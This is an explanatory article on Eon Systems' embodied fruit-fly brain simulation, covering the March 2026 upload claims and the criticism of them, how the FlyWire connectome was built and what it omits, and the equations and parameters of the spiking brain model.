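# Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly: a whole-brain model controlling a virtual body

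## What Eon Systems showed in March 2026

Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly is a computer program in which a model of an adult fly's brain steers a virtual fly body around a virtual arena. Eon, a company in San Francisco, released a video of it in March 2026, and a day later its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded an animal. The work belongs to the field of brain emulation, which tries to reproduce what a brain does by recreating its internal causal workings in a computer, at some stated level of detail. An upload is a more ambitious kind of emulation that reproduces a particular animal or person rather than a typical member of the species.

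On its page about its aims, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, Eon Systems describes its team as dedicated to producing the world's highest-fidelity brain emulation and, in time, "digital human intelligence". The company began with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* because so much of the groundwork already existed. Biologists have studied the species for decades, and its brain is small enough that they have mapped all of it, yet a fly can learn, navigate and court a mate.

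### The video

The left half of the screen shows a fly walking around a sandpit scattered with slices of banana. The right half shows a cloud of flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain, with a caption underneath that, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, reads "simultaneous brain emulation". Eon's technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the sequence. The fly follows taste cues towards the food. Virtual dust builds up on it as it walks, so it stops to clean its antennae with its forelegs, then walks on to the food and begins to eat.

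Taste cues guide the fly to the food, though a viewer will probably assume that it has seen the banana. The banana slices are only a picture laid over the food source. Flies have taste receptors on their legs as well as on the proboscis, the extendable mouthpart they feed with, so they can taste the ground they walk on. The dust is also fictional. The program activates the neurons that would respond if something touched the antennae, and the fly then starts cleaning.

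The dots on the right come from a model of the fly's visual system, not from the separate model that switches walking, grooming and feeding on and off, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation. Eon's team connected the visual model to the main one, but described its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect so far on what the fly does. So although the dots look like a live view of the brain that is moving the fly, a burst of light among them when the fly starts to groom is not evidence that the viewer is seeing the cause of the grooming.

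The simulated fly can perform only a few behaviours. It does not take off; Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), a generally favourable account, notes that it only flaps its wings on the ground. It also does not flee from danger. Eon's team found that, in the brain model by itself, activity in the neurons that detect an approaching object activates the neurons that trigger escape, but the team had not yet given the virtual body an escape behaviour to perform.

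### Neurons, wiring and the nerve cord

A neuron, or nerve cell, adds up the signals it receives from other neurons. When the total passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. A simulation needs to have each synapse's type right. If the types were reversed, a circuit that starts feeding when the fly tastes sugar might suppress feeding instead.

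A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) describes it as a table of numbers, in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses that run from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. If each entry also has a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition, the table is a rough guide to how activity in one neuron affects the others. Eon used the FlyWire connectome, a map of one adult female fly's brain that a large research consortium published in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

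Such a map shows which cells can influence which, and through how many contacts, but it contains no activity. Simulating the brain also requires rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the rules in Eon's brain model are very simple.

In a living fly, signals travel from the brain to the legs and wings along descending neurons, of which there are more than 1,000. These neurons end in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. There, by Preserving Hope's count, some 15,000 neurons do the detailed work of turning a signal for "walk forward" into the coordinated movement of six legs. The FlyWire map stops short of the nerve cord, and so does Eon's model. Software that came with the virtual body does the cord's job. (Newer maps do include the cord, among them the map of a male fly that Mineault discusses, and he considers this a potential "game changer" for simulations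 of this kind.)

The last term is the closed loop, in which an animal's movement changes what it senses, and what it senses changes its next movement. In the video, the fly takes a step and its legs touch a different patch of ground, which changes the activity of its taste neurons and affects the direction of its next step. Earlier work with the same brain model had no such loop; researchers only switched on chosen neurons and looked at which others became active. Closing the loop is a real addition, since a living brain always works in one. But it is not a demanding test of a brain model, because a thermostat and a heater also form a closed loop.

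### Three announcements in four days

Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist who co-founded Eon and advises it, posted the video on X together with a Substack essay about "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload". *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* (Barrientos) dates the announcement to 7 March 2026. By the following morning, Clark (2026) was quoting from the announcement to an online discussion group in *The First whole-brain emulation*.

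His main claim, which Tangermann quotes from the essay in *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, was that the video showed the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Each qualifier sets the fly apart from earlier work. "Embodiment" separates it from the 2024 version of the brain model, which covered the whole brain but had no body. "Emulation" separates it from a 2025 simulated fly by a team that included DeepMind researchers. That fly had a detailed body, but its controllers had learned to move it through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. "Whole-brain" and "multiple behaviors" presumably separate it from projects such as OpenWorm, an attempt to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. With all these qualifiers, the claim to be first is plausible if the brain model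 counts as an emulation.

Wissner-Gross also wrote that his readers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", wired neuron to neuron from electron-microscope data and "making a body move", and "not an animation" or a reinforcement-learning program imitating biology. This is a fair description of where the wiring came from, but it is less helpful about the movement. The fly's gait comes from controllers that, as Eon's team explained three days later, had themselves been trained to imitate the walking of real flies.

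The next day, 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, a thread on X with a different cut of the video: "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." He said the result needed only four ingredients: the graph of connections, the strength of each connection as measured by its number of synapses, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron spikes. He found it "crazy that this worked" and took it as a sign of how much information the wiring alone holds.

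Andregg included caveats in the same thread. Nobody had scanned the body of the mapped fly, so Eon could not trace the neurons that run to its muscles. Eon instead connected the virtual body to brain activity known to accompany particular movements. The model's connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. He wrote that nobody knows whether the simulated fly has any experience, but that Eon takes the possibility seriously. Both founders cited accuracy figures. Wissner-Gross gave 95% for the 2024 brain model, and Andregg gave 91% for the "uploaded fly" without explaining what the 91% measured.

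The posts reached millions of people. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that Elon Musk replied "wow" and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis replied that the fly was a living being. Some neuroscientists already knew of the project. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that she had seen Eon present a poster on its virtual fly at the 2025 Society for Neuroscience conference. She said the company had approached her and a colleague about a collaboration early that year, but it never happened.

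Eon's technical post followed on 10 March, and its tone is quite different. It credits the work to Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu, but not to Andregg or Wissner-Gross. The team called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and an integration of existing models, and warned against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. They never called this fly an upload in the post, preferring "embodied fly", and thought it best understood as a platform for research and demonstration.

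Eon's descriptions of the work continued to differ. Andregg told The Verge that he stood by his claim, though he later conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica". Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the brain model, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He acknowledged that the company had partly intended to present something exciting that was no longer science fiction. Andregg's claims were the strongest and the most widely read, while the five people who did the work put their names to much more modest ones.

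Outsiders had little to check either version against. Eon published no scientific paper with the video. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model's code was public from earlier published research, but that Eon had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body. The announcements differ even on the size of the model. Wissner-Gross wrote of more than 125,000 neurons, in a passage Human Progress reprinted, while the technical post gives approximately 140,000.

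### Published parts, and what the dispute is about

Eon assembled its fly from published parts. The wiring came from FlyWire, the brain model from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shiu and colleagues, and the visual model from another *Nature* paper of the same year. The body is NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly from researchers in Lausanne that runs on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. Eon's contribution was to join these parts in a closed loop, which both critics and supporters regard as useful engineering. They disagree about how much the brain model contributes to the behaviour shown in the video. Wissner-Gross wrote that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Preserving Hope and the Carboncopies Foundation reply that the virtual body already contains routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model may be doing little more than choosing which routine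 runs and when. They argue that a few lines of ordinary code could have made much the same choices, and the video would have looked no different.

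## The anatomical evidence: how the fly's brain was mapped and what the map leaves out

The wiring, which Eon did not make, is the part of its fly that comes most directly from a real animal. It is the FlyWire connectome, built by hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories under Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung of Princeton University. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the connectome, which anyone can download. The many consortium members listed in the paper include Philip Shiu, who built the brain model at the University of California, Berkeley, before he joined Eon.

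### From one brain to a wiring diagram

The raw material is a stack of photographs. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, screened the brains of several seven-day-old female flies, picked one, and cut it into sections about 40 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. They photographed the sections in a transmission electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through each slice, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. At that scale one can see the gap between two neurons at a synapse and the tiny packets of transmitter on the sending side. (The images later turned out to be mirror-reversed, which consortium members noticed because a normally lopsided structure in the brain leaned the wrong way. The published labels now give the fly's true left and right.)

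Dorkenwald's team then had to follow each neuron through the stack. One neural network aligned the sections by estimating how far each had shifted relative to its neighbour. A second marked the boundaries between cells, and software joined the outlined regions across sections into three-dimensional shapes. Automated tracing sometimes fuses two neurons or breaks one into pieces, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting these mistakes by hand. The proofreaders included professional teams, fly biologists who needed particular neurons for their research, and volunteers from Eyewire, an online game in which players trace neurons. The professionals practised on an average of more than 200 cells each before they could edit the real map. Proofreaders later rechecked 826 finished neurons, and the original shapes scored 99.2% for agreement with the revised ones, measured by volume.

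The map is much less complete for synapses than for neurons. A program from another research team found about 130 million synapses and recorded each as a pair of points, one on the sending neuron and one on the receiving neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach 94% of the sending points to a proofread neuron, but only 45% of the receiving points. Most receiving points sit on fine twigs, and the proofreaders had concentrated on the thicker branches. The wiring diagram contains only the 54.5 million synapses with an identified neuron at both ends, fewer than half of those the program found. More proofreading would not help much, because raising the 45% to 50% would mean checking over 700,000 more fragments.

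The map misses some synapses but few strong connections, because neurons that strongly influence each other usually share many synapses, and the map captures nearly all connections of ten or more synapses. Weak connections are easier to miss. The proportion of missing synapses also varies between brain regions, so any simulation that uses synapse counts as connection strengths will make the connections in some regions too weak.

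### Telling excitation from inhibition

To know whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets, one needs to know which transmitter it releases. In insects, human experts cannot reliably identify the transmitter from electron microscope images. Laboratory methods can identify it, but they take weeks for each cell type, and biologists had identified it this way for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the central brain.

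Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to identify which transmitter a neuron releases. They took neurons whose transmitter was already known, cut out a cube of the image 640 nanometres across around each release site, and trained the network to sort the cubes among six transmitters. They then tested it on 185 neurons that had been kept out of the training. The network classified 87% of individual synapses correctly. When each neuron was assigned the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses, 94% of neurons were classified correctly.

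Across the whole brain, the predictions agreed with the literature for 91% of the cell types whose transmitter biologists already knew. (Andregg's 91% is a separate figure that most likely comes from laboratory tests of the brain model.) The errors were concentrated in certain groups of cells. For serotonin, the rarest of the six transmitters in the training data, the network was right for only a third of known cell types. It also labelled Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, as releasing dopamine, but they release acetylcholine.

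The effect of such errors depends on how a simulation uses the labels. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used them only to set each neuron's sign (excitatory or inhibitory). They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. A mislabelled Kenyon cell therefore still gets the right sign, since dopamine and acetylcholine both count as excitatory. The harmful errors are those that confuse acetylcholine with GABA or glutamate. The network correctly labelled 91% of known acetylcholine types, 91% of glutamate types and 96% of GABA types, but thousands of neurons in the model could still have the wrong sign.

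### Why the counts differ, and how typical the fly is

Shiu and colleagues give their model "more than 125,000" neurons in their abstract and 127,400 in their methods, while the published map has 139,255. FlyWire releases numbered versions of the map as proofreading advances, and Shiu's team used an earlier one, version 630. That version had 127,978 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, with the central brain finished and the optic lobes, which process vision, about 80% complete. Shiu's team simulated a few hundred fewer neurons than version 630 contains. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe version 783, in which the optic lobes are finished.

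Eon's announcements gave two sizes for the model, which match these two versions. Most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. They are important for vision but hardly matter for feeding and antennal grooming, whose circuits are in the central brain.

The "50 million connections" cited in many accounts are individual synapses, of which the map has 54.5 million where the neurons on both sides are known. Dorkenwald and colleagues use "connection" to mean all the synapses from one neuron to another. Counted that way, the map has about 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses, the minimum they use to filter out false detections. The largest connection has more than 2,400 synapses.

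All these figures describe one fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested how far they hold for others by comparing FlyWire with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. Both flies had largely the same types of cell in the same numbers, and their strong connections mostly matched. But an earlier version of the paper, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes reveals principles of circuit stereotypy and variation*, called the exact strength of connections "surprisingly variable within and across animals". The most common cell type in the mushroom body, a centre for learning, was almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire fly.

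This helps the brain model, which Shiu's team built to predict what flies in general do. It does less to support the claim that Eon uploaded a particular fly, because the connections that are easiest to trust are the ones most flies share.

### What the wiring does not record

Even a map of every synapse would leave out much of what determines how a brain behaves, including the receptors on the receiving cell. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on these receptors as well as on the transmitter, according to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*. This matters most for glutamate, which about 24% of fly neurons release and which can do either. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate always inhibits, as it usually seems to in flies. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

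The map also omits electrical synapses, which are channels that carry current directly from one neuron to the next, because the FlyWire images are not sharp enough to show them. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect that better images might.

Neuromodulators are harder to add. These chemicals change how neurons respond, sometimes far from where they are released, and they include many of the fly's roughly 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones. Shiu's team found an example in a type of feeding neuron called Usnea. In living flies, switching Usnea on or off strongly affects whether the fly extends its proboscis, but the brain model predicted no such role for it. The team suspected that Usnea works through a neuropeptide. When they suppressed a gene in Usnea alone that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The map may therefore show the wiring around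 a cell correctly and still not explain what the cell does.

A count of synapses does not measure how strongly they act. The brain model relies on the assumption that more synapses should mean a stronger effect, other things being equal, and Shiu's team gave every synapse the same strength. However, Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can pass ten times as much current as an excitatory one for the same driving voltage. Shiu's team found that changing the balance between inhibition and excitation by 50% made little difference to the model's predictions, but a tenfold difference is far outside the range they tested.

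The map also does not record resting activity. Many neurons in a living brain fire all the time, and other neurons control them by inhibiting them. Shiu and colleagues had no data on resting rates, so they set every neuron's to zero. In their model, inhibiting an inactive neuron therefore has no effect. In a living brain, one neuron commonly triggers a behaviour by silencing another that was suppressing it, but this cannot work in the model unless some other input is already driving the circuit.

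Finally, the images do not show what state the animal was in. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a full one. According to Shiu and colleagues, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few neurons just beyond them, while thirst changes the water-sensing neurons. The brain model includes neither effect, so hunger and thirst cannot change how it responds to a stimulus.

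The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much these gaps can matter. Its connectome has only about 300 neurons and includes the electrical synapses, yet Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the anatomical connections alone poorly predicted how activity spread. They attribute this to chemical signals that travel outside synapses. They expect their own model to fail in the same way in fly circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulators, and to do badly where constant background inhibition is important. Other methods could supply some of the missing information. For example, measuring which genes each type of neuron uses would help identify its receptors, while resting activity has to be recorded in living flies.

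### A brain without its nerve cord

Zheng and colleagues imaged the brain on its own, so the 1,303 descending neurons in the map end at a cut surface in the neck. Another 2,362 neurons, which carry signals up from the body, begin there. The map's 106 motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract, all belong to the head. Those for the legs and wings are in the missing nerve cord.

The map therefore supports some of the behaviours in Eon's video better than others. It covers feeding most fully, with the taste neurons of the proboscis, the motor neurons that extend it, and all the neurons in between, which is why Shiu's team tested their model on feeding first. For antennal grooming, the map contains about half of the pathway, from the touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae to the descending neurons that start the grooming. For walking, it can show which descending neurons might become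 active, but it contains none of the circuitry that determines which leg the fly lifts.

According to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output in the Drosophila Male Adult Nerve Cord connectome*, that circuitry has to carry out the brain's commands, adjust movements to what the body senses, and coordinate body parts with millisecond precision. The FlyWire map would not supply any of this, however much it improved.

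### Maps that join brain and cord

Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. Bates, Phelps and colleagues published the first in *Nature* in June 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They removed the brain and cord of an adult female in one piece, cut them into 7,010 sections, and collected the sections on a tape that feeds through an electron microscope. A team of 155 proofreaders corrected the automated tracing over about three and a half years. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, one of the project's leaders, described "the previous connectomes" as "kind of a brain in a vat".

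With both halves in one map, the team could estimate which sensory neurons most influence each motor neuron. They simulated a steady signal entering a chosen neuron and spreading through the network. Each neuron's activity was the weighted sum of its inputs, with each input weighted by its share of the synapses onto that neuron. The influence score is based on the activity that eventually reaches the target. The team calculated about 24 billion scores, one for each pair of neurons. The method ignores the difference between excitation and inhibition, and they warn that the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

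The strongest influences are local. Sensory neurons in the pharynx, for example, have the strongest influence on its motor neurons. When the pharynx moves, those sensory neurons respond, and their signals affect its next movement. Most other body parts have similar loops. These circuits are in the brain and nerve cord, the only parts the map covers, and not inside the legs and other appendages, where Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* places them. Longer and generally weaker connections link the loops through descending and ascending neurons. The team sorted these long-range neurons into groups that seem to serve particular behaviours, such as walking, grooming, feeding and escape.

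Landing illustrates how the long and short connections work together. In the preprint, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025) trace a descending neuron that responds to an approaching surface and is wired to extend the legs. An ascending neuron that receives touch signals from the legs is wired to inhibit that descending neuron. If the circuit works as the anatomy suggests, the legs stretch out until they touch something and then relax.

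The brain's centres for navigation and smell connect only weakly to the motor neurons, and the team describes such regions as "supervisory but not essential for action". Anita Devineni, a biologist at Emory University who did not take part, told The Transmitter that organs largely control themselves, with "gentle nudges" from further away.

If much of the brain only steers circuits that can run by themselves, then Eon's design, in which a brain model chooses a behaviour and separate software moves the legs, is a fair likeness of how control is divided in a real fly. But that software would then replace the part of the nervous system that does most of the moment-to-moment control.

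The second map is of a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) released it in October 2025 as a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, and Berg and colleagues published the final version in *Cell* in September 2026. It has 166,691 neurons, the most of any brain map so far, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*. Berg's team labelled motor neurons with the muscles they control and studied how much information could pass from each sense to each group of muscles. The neck was a bottleneck, as one would expect where a few thousand fibres join the brain to the nerve cord. Male and female flies differ mostly in the higher centres of the brain, while their sensory and motor neurons are largely the same, so a male map should be a reasonable guide to how a female walks.

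| | FlyWire | Brain-and-cord map | Male map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Dorkenwald and colleagues | Bates and colleagues | Berg and colleagues |
| Coverage | Female brain | Female brain and nerve cord | Male brain and nerve cord |
| Neurons | 139,255 | 155,916 | 166,691 |
| Detected synapses with a known cell at both ends | About 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Proofreading effort | 33 person-years | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years |

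The data behind both newer maps were public before Eon released its video. A successor to Eon's fly could use them to replace much of the walking software with a simulated nerve cord. Signals from the brain would pass down the descending neurons into the cord's circuits and out through the motor neurons, and sensors on the virtual legs would send signals back. Researchers could then run a far harder test than the one in the video, checking whether a walking rhythm emerges from the wiring and whether silencing a particular neuron disturbs it the same way as in a living fly.

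The swap would not be simple. Both maps stop at the edge of the central nervous system, so the virtual body would need either muscles or a rule for turning motor neuron spikes into forces on the joints. Researchers have matched motor neurons to muscles using earlier anatomical studies. In the female map, only 18% of synapses have identified cells at both ends. Unlike FlyWire, it also lacks the lamina, the first relay for signals from the eye. Simulating a cord requires the same guesses about receptors, neuromodulators and resting activity as simulating a brain, and timing matters more in the cord's circuits. The female map's makers plan to add information about neuropeptides.

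Bates and colleagues recorded one of the mapped fly's habits before dissecting it. They let it walk in a Y-shaped maze for two hours, and it turned right on 70% of 582 choices. Anyone who builds an emulation from its wiring could check whether the emulation also prefers to turn right. A match would be modest evidence that something particular to that animal had carried over, since a simulation with any turning bias has an even chance of favoring the right.

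## The brain model: from wiring map to simulated spikes

Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working simulation by giving all of its neurons the same rule for when to spike. The rule, called the leaky integrate-and-fire model, is among the simplest that still resemble how a nerve cell behaves. Excitatory input raises the neuron's voltage and inhibitory input lowers it. The neuron spikes if its voltage reaches a threshold. When the input stops, the voltage leaks back towards a resting value.

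### The equations

Each neuron has a voltage, *v*, and an input variable, *g*, which holds what it has recently received from other neurons. Both are in millivolts, and they change over time according to two equations:

*T* × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)

*τ* × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

In the first, the voltage moves towards the resting value plus *g*, and the membrane time constant *T* controls how quickly. In the second, *g* fades to zero with time constant *τ*. A third rule links the neurons. Shortly after neuron *j* spikes, the input variable of every neuron *i* downstream of it jumps:

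*g*<sub>i</sub> → *g*<sub>i</sub> + *W* × *A*<sub>ij</sub>

*A*<sub>ij</sub> is the signed synapse count from the wiring map, and *W* is the weight of a single synapse. When a neuron spikes, it sends input downstream, its voltage returns to rest and its *g* resets to zero, so any input that has not yet taken effect is lost. The model does not simulate the shape of the spike.

| Quantity | Value | What it does |
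|---|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV | Where the voltage settles without input, and where it returns after a spike |
| Threshold | −45 mV | Voltage at which the neuron spikes |
| Membrane time constant, *T* | 20 ms | How slowly the voltage follows its input |
| Synaptic decay, *τ* | 5 ms | How long the input lasts |
| Delay | 1.8 ms | Time from a spike to its effect on the next neuron |
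| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Pause after a spike, during which the voltage cannot change |
| Weight per synapse, *W* | 0.275 mV | How much one synapse adds to *g* |

The membrane time constant is the product of the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and its resistance, which determines how slowly charge leaks away. A capacitance of 2 µF/cm² times a resistance of 10 kΩ·cm² gives 0.02 seconds, or 20 ms. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) had used the same capacitance, resistance, resting voltage and threshold to simulate 60 neurons in the fly's internal compass. They chose values typical of a generic spiking neuron, and these also agreed with various measurements in flies.

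Shiu's team gave these generic values to all 127,400 neurons. *Describing Brian 2 Models with SONATA*, the SONATA extension's guide to a file format for neural simulations, describes the model as having a single template for all the neurons and 14,687,178 connections that differ only in their weights.

The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it. To imitate sugar on the proboscis, the program sends the sugar-sensing neurons pulses at random times, at a chosen average rate such as 100 per second. Each pulse adds 68.75 mV, as much as 250 synapses, which is enough to make the neuron spike. The wiring and the equations determine all activity further downstream.

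Shiu's team ran 30 one-second simulations for each experiment. Each took about five minutes on one processor thread, which is about 300 times slower than real time, but better hardware largely removes this problem. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the whole network onto 12 Intel chips designed for spiking neurons and ran it orders of magnitude faster.

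### The one free parameter

Shiu's team took every number in the table from earlier models and recordings except the weight per synapse, which they chose themselves. They picked a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second made MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. Because they tuned the model to feeding and not to grooming, its predictions about grooming are a somewhat more independent test.

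To see how much the choice mattered, the team raised and lowered the weight by 30% and repeated the 164 simulated experiments that had laboratory data. With heavier synapses, 95% of the predictions agreed with those of the original model, and with lighter synapses, 90% did. The check was slightly lenient, because the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Even so, water-sensing neurons became significantly less able to activate MN9 when the synapses were lighter. The team did not vary the threshold separately, because raising the weight has essentially the same effect as narrowing the gap between rest and threshold.

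The weight also determines how far activity spreads. *From perception to valence*, a study of how flies process sweetness, reran the model with the weight adjusted to make activity from the taste neurons travel more or less far through the brain. Whether a neuron "responds to sugar" in the model can therefore depend on the weight as well as on the wiring.

A weight that suits one map may not suit another. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applied the same equations and 0.275 mV weight to the newer female map that includes the nerve cord. In that map, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synaptic links on average, against about 200 in an earlier whole-brain map. Without a correction, the cell has much less influence in the simulation. Shiu's weight partly compensates for synapses missing from the FlyWire map, so a more complete map would need a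 smaller weight.

### How many synapses it takes to fire a neuron

Suppose that a neuron is at rest when *n* excitatory synapses onto it become active at the same moment. Its input variable jumps from zero to 0.275*n* mV. Solving the two equations from that point gives the voltage at *t* milliseconds after the input arrives:

*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub> = (0.275*n* / 3) × (e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>)

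The voltage rises, peaks at *t* = (20/3) × ln 4, or about 9.2 ms, and then falls. Its peak is only 0.157 times the original jump in *g* because the input fades four times faster than the voltage responds.

The neuron spikes when its voltage rises 7 mV, from −52 to −45 mV. The voltage rise peaks at about 0.157 times the jump in synaptic input, so the input must jump by 7 / 0.157, or about 44.5 mV. Each synapse adds 0.275 mV, so 162 synapses must act at once. With 161, the voltage peaks at 6.97 mV above rest and the neuron doesn't spike. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* also gives a figure of roughly 160. Well above this minimum, the neuron spikes sooner, taking about 2 ms with 324 synapses.

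In Shiu and colleagues' equations, one synapse adds 0.275 mV to *g*, which raises the voltage itself by at most 0.043 mV. They describe the 0.275 mV as the change in voltage that a single synapse causes, which would suggest that 26 synapses are enough to make a neuron fire, too low by a factor of about six.

Very few pairs of neurons share 162 synapses. The version of the model that Wang and colleagues ran has about 15 million connections and roughly 50 million synapses, an average of three to four synapses per connection. One spike from a neuron therefore rarely makes another neuron spike in the model. Activity spreads when many neurons fire at about the same time, or when a few fire repeatedly.

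Repeated firing makes it much easier to trigger a spike, because each new input arrives before the effect of the last one has faded. If a neuron makes *n* synapses onto another and spikes *r* times a second, the receiving neuron's voltage settles at around 0.275 × *n* × *r* × 0.005 mV above rest. This reaches the 7 mV needed to fire when *n* × *r* is about 5,100, so at 100 spikes a second 51 synapses are enough. For example, a group of vibration-sensitive neurons in the antenna makes 103 synapses onto aBN1, a neuron in the grooming circuit. One simultaneous spike from the whole group would not fire aBN1, but steady firing at about 50 spikes a second would if nothing inhibited it.

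A connection of ten synapses or fewer can never make a resting neuron fire by itself, because the refractory period keeps ordinary neurons below about 450 spikes a second. Most connections are this weak. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, which used the same version of the map as Shiu's team, counted 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses. The model has 14.7 million connections in all, so about four-fifths of them must have four synapses or fewer. One spike through four synapses moves the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.17 mV, about 2.5% of the way to threshold.

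These weak connections can still matter together. The roughly 12 million of them contain at least 12 million synapses, around a quarter of the total, and 41 neurons with four synapses each could make a shared target fire if they all spiked at once. Weak connections are also the least reliable part of the map, so Dorkenwald and colleagues left out those with fewer than five synapses, a cut-off they call "reasonable but arbitrary". Shiu's model keeps every connection, but *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), which builds on Shiu's work, drops those with fewer than five.

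### What the simplifications cost

Because every neuron in Shiu's model has the same properties, 162 synapses will fire any of them, whatever its size. In a living fly, a large neuron usually needs more input because more charge leaks out through its larger membrane, so the model will tend to make large neurons too easy to excite. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* simulates the circuit around the giant fibre, an unusually large descending neuron that triggers escape, and gives that cell its own membrane resistance.

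The neurons also have no shape. A synapse beside the place where spikes start counts as much as one at the end of a distant branch, and all the inputs mix at a single point. This poorly describes a cell such as CT1, which spans a whole optic lobe and handles signals from different parts of the eye in nearly separate compartments. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review of how researchers use wiring maps, argue that models with point-like neurons can predict the behavior of populations but not of individual cells. That seems too strict, since Shiu's team made many predictions about single types of neuron that held up in the laboratory, but their argument is a good reason to distrust any one cell's exact firing rate. Shiu and colleagues think the absolute rates are unlikely to be accurate and prefer to compare rates between conditions.

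Shiu's model also leaves out any limit on how far an input can push the voltage. In a real neuron, the effect of an inhibitory synapse shrinks as the voltage approaches a level called the reversal potential, and the giant fibre simulation includes this. In Shiu's model, every synapse adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of the voltage. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest inhibitory connection has a weight of 2,405 synapses. By the equations above, one spike through it would take a resting neuron to about −156 mV, far below what living cells reach. Such connections are rare, but the model will exaggerate how long they silence their targets.

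Many neurons in the early visual system never spike. They release transmitter in amounts that vary smoothly with their voltage, so they can pass on changes too small to trigger a spike. In Shiu's model these cells can signal only by spiking, like all the others, so such small changes have no effect on any other neuron.

Every neuron in the model starts at zero activity, so any spike must originate from the neurons that the experimenter stimulated, which makes the results easy to interpret. A feeding neuron called Phantom illustrates the drawback. In living flies, activating Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it does not. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, one of the neurons that drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally suppresses Roundup, and that Phantom lifts this suppression. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so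 inhibiting it has no effect.

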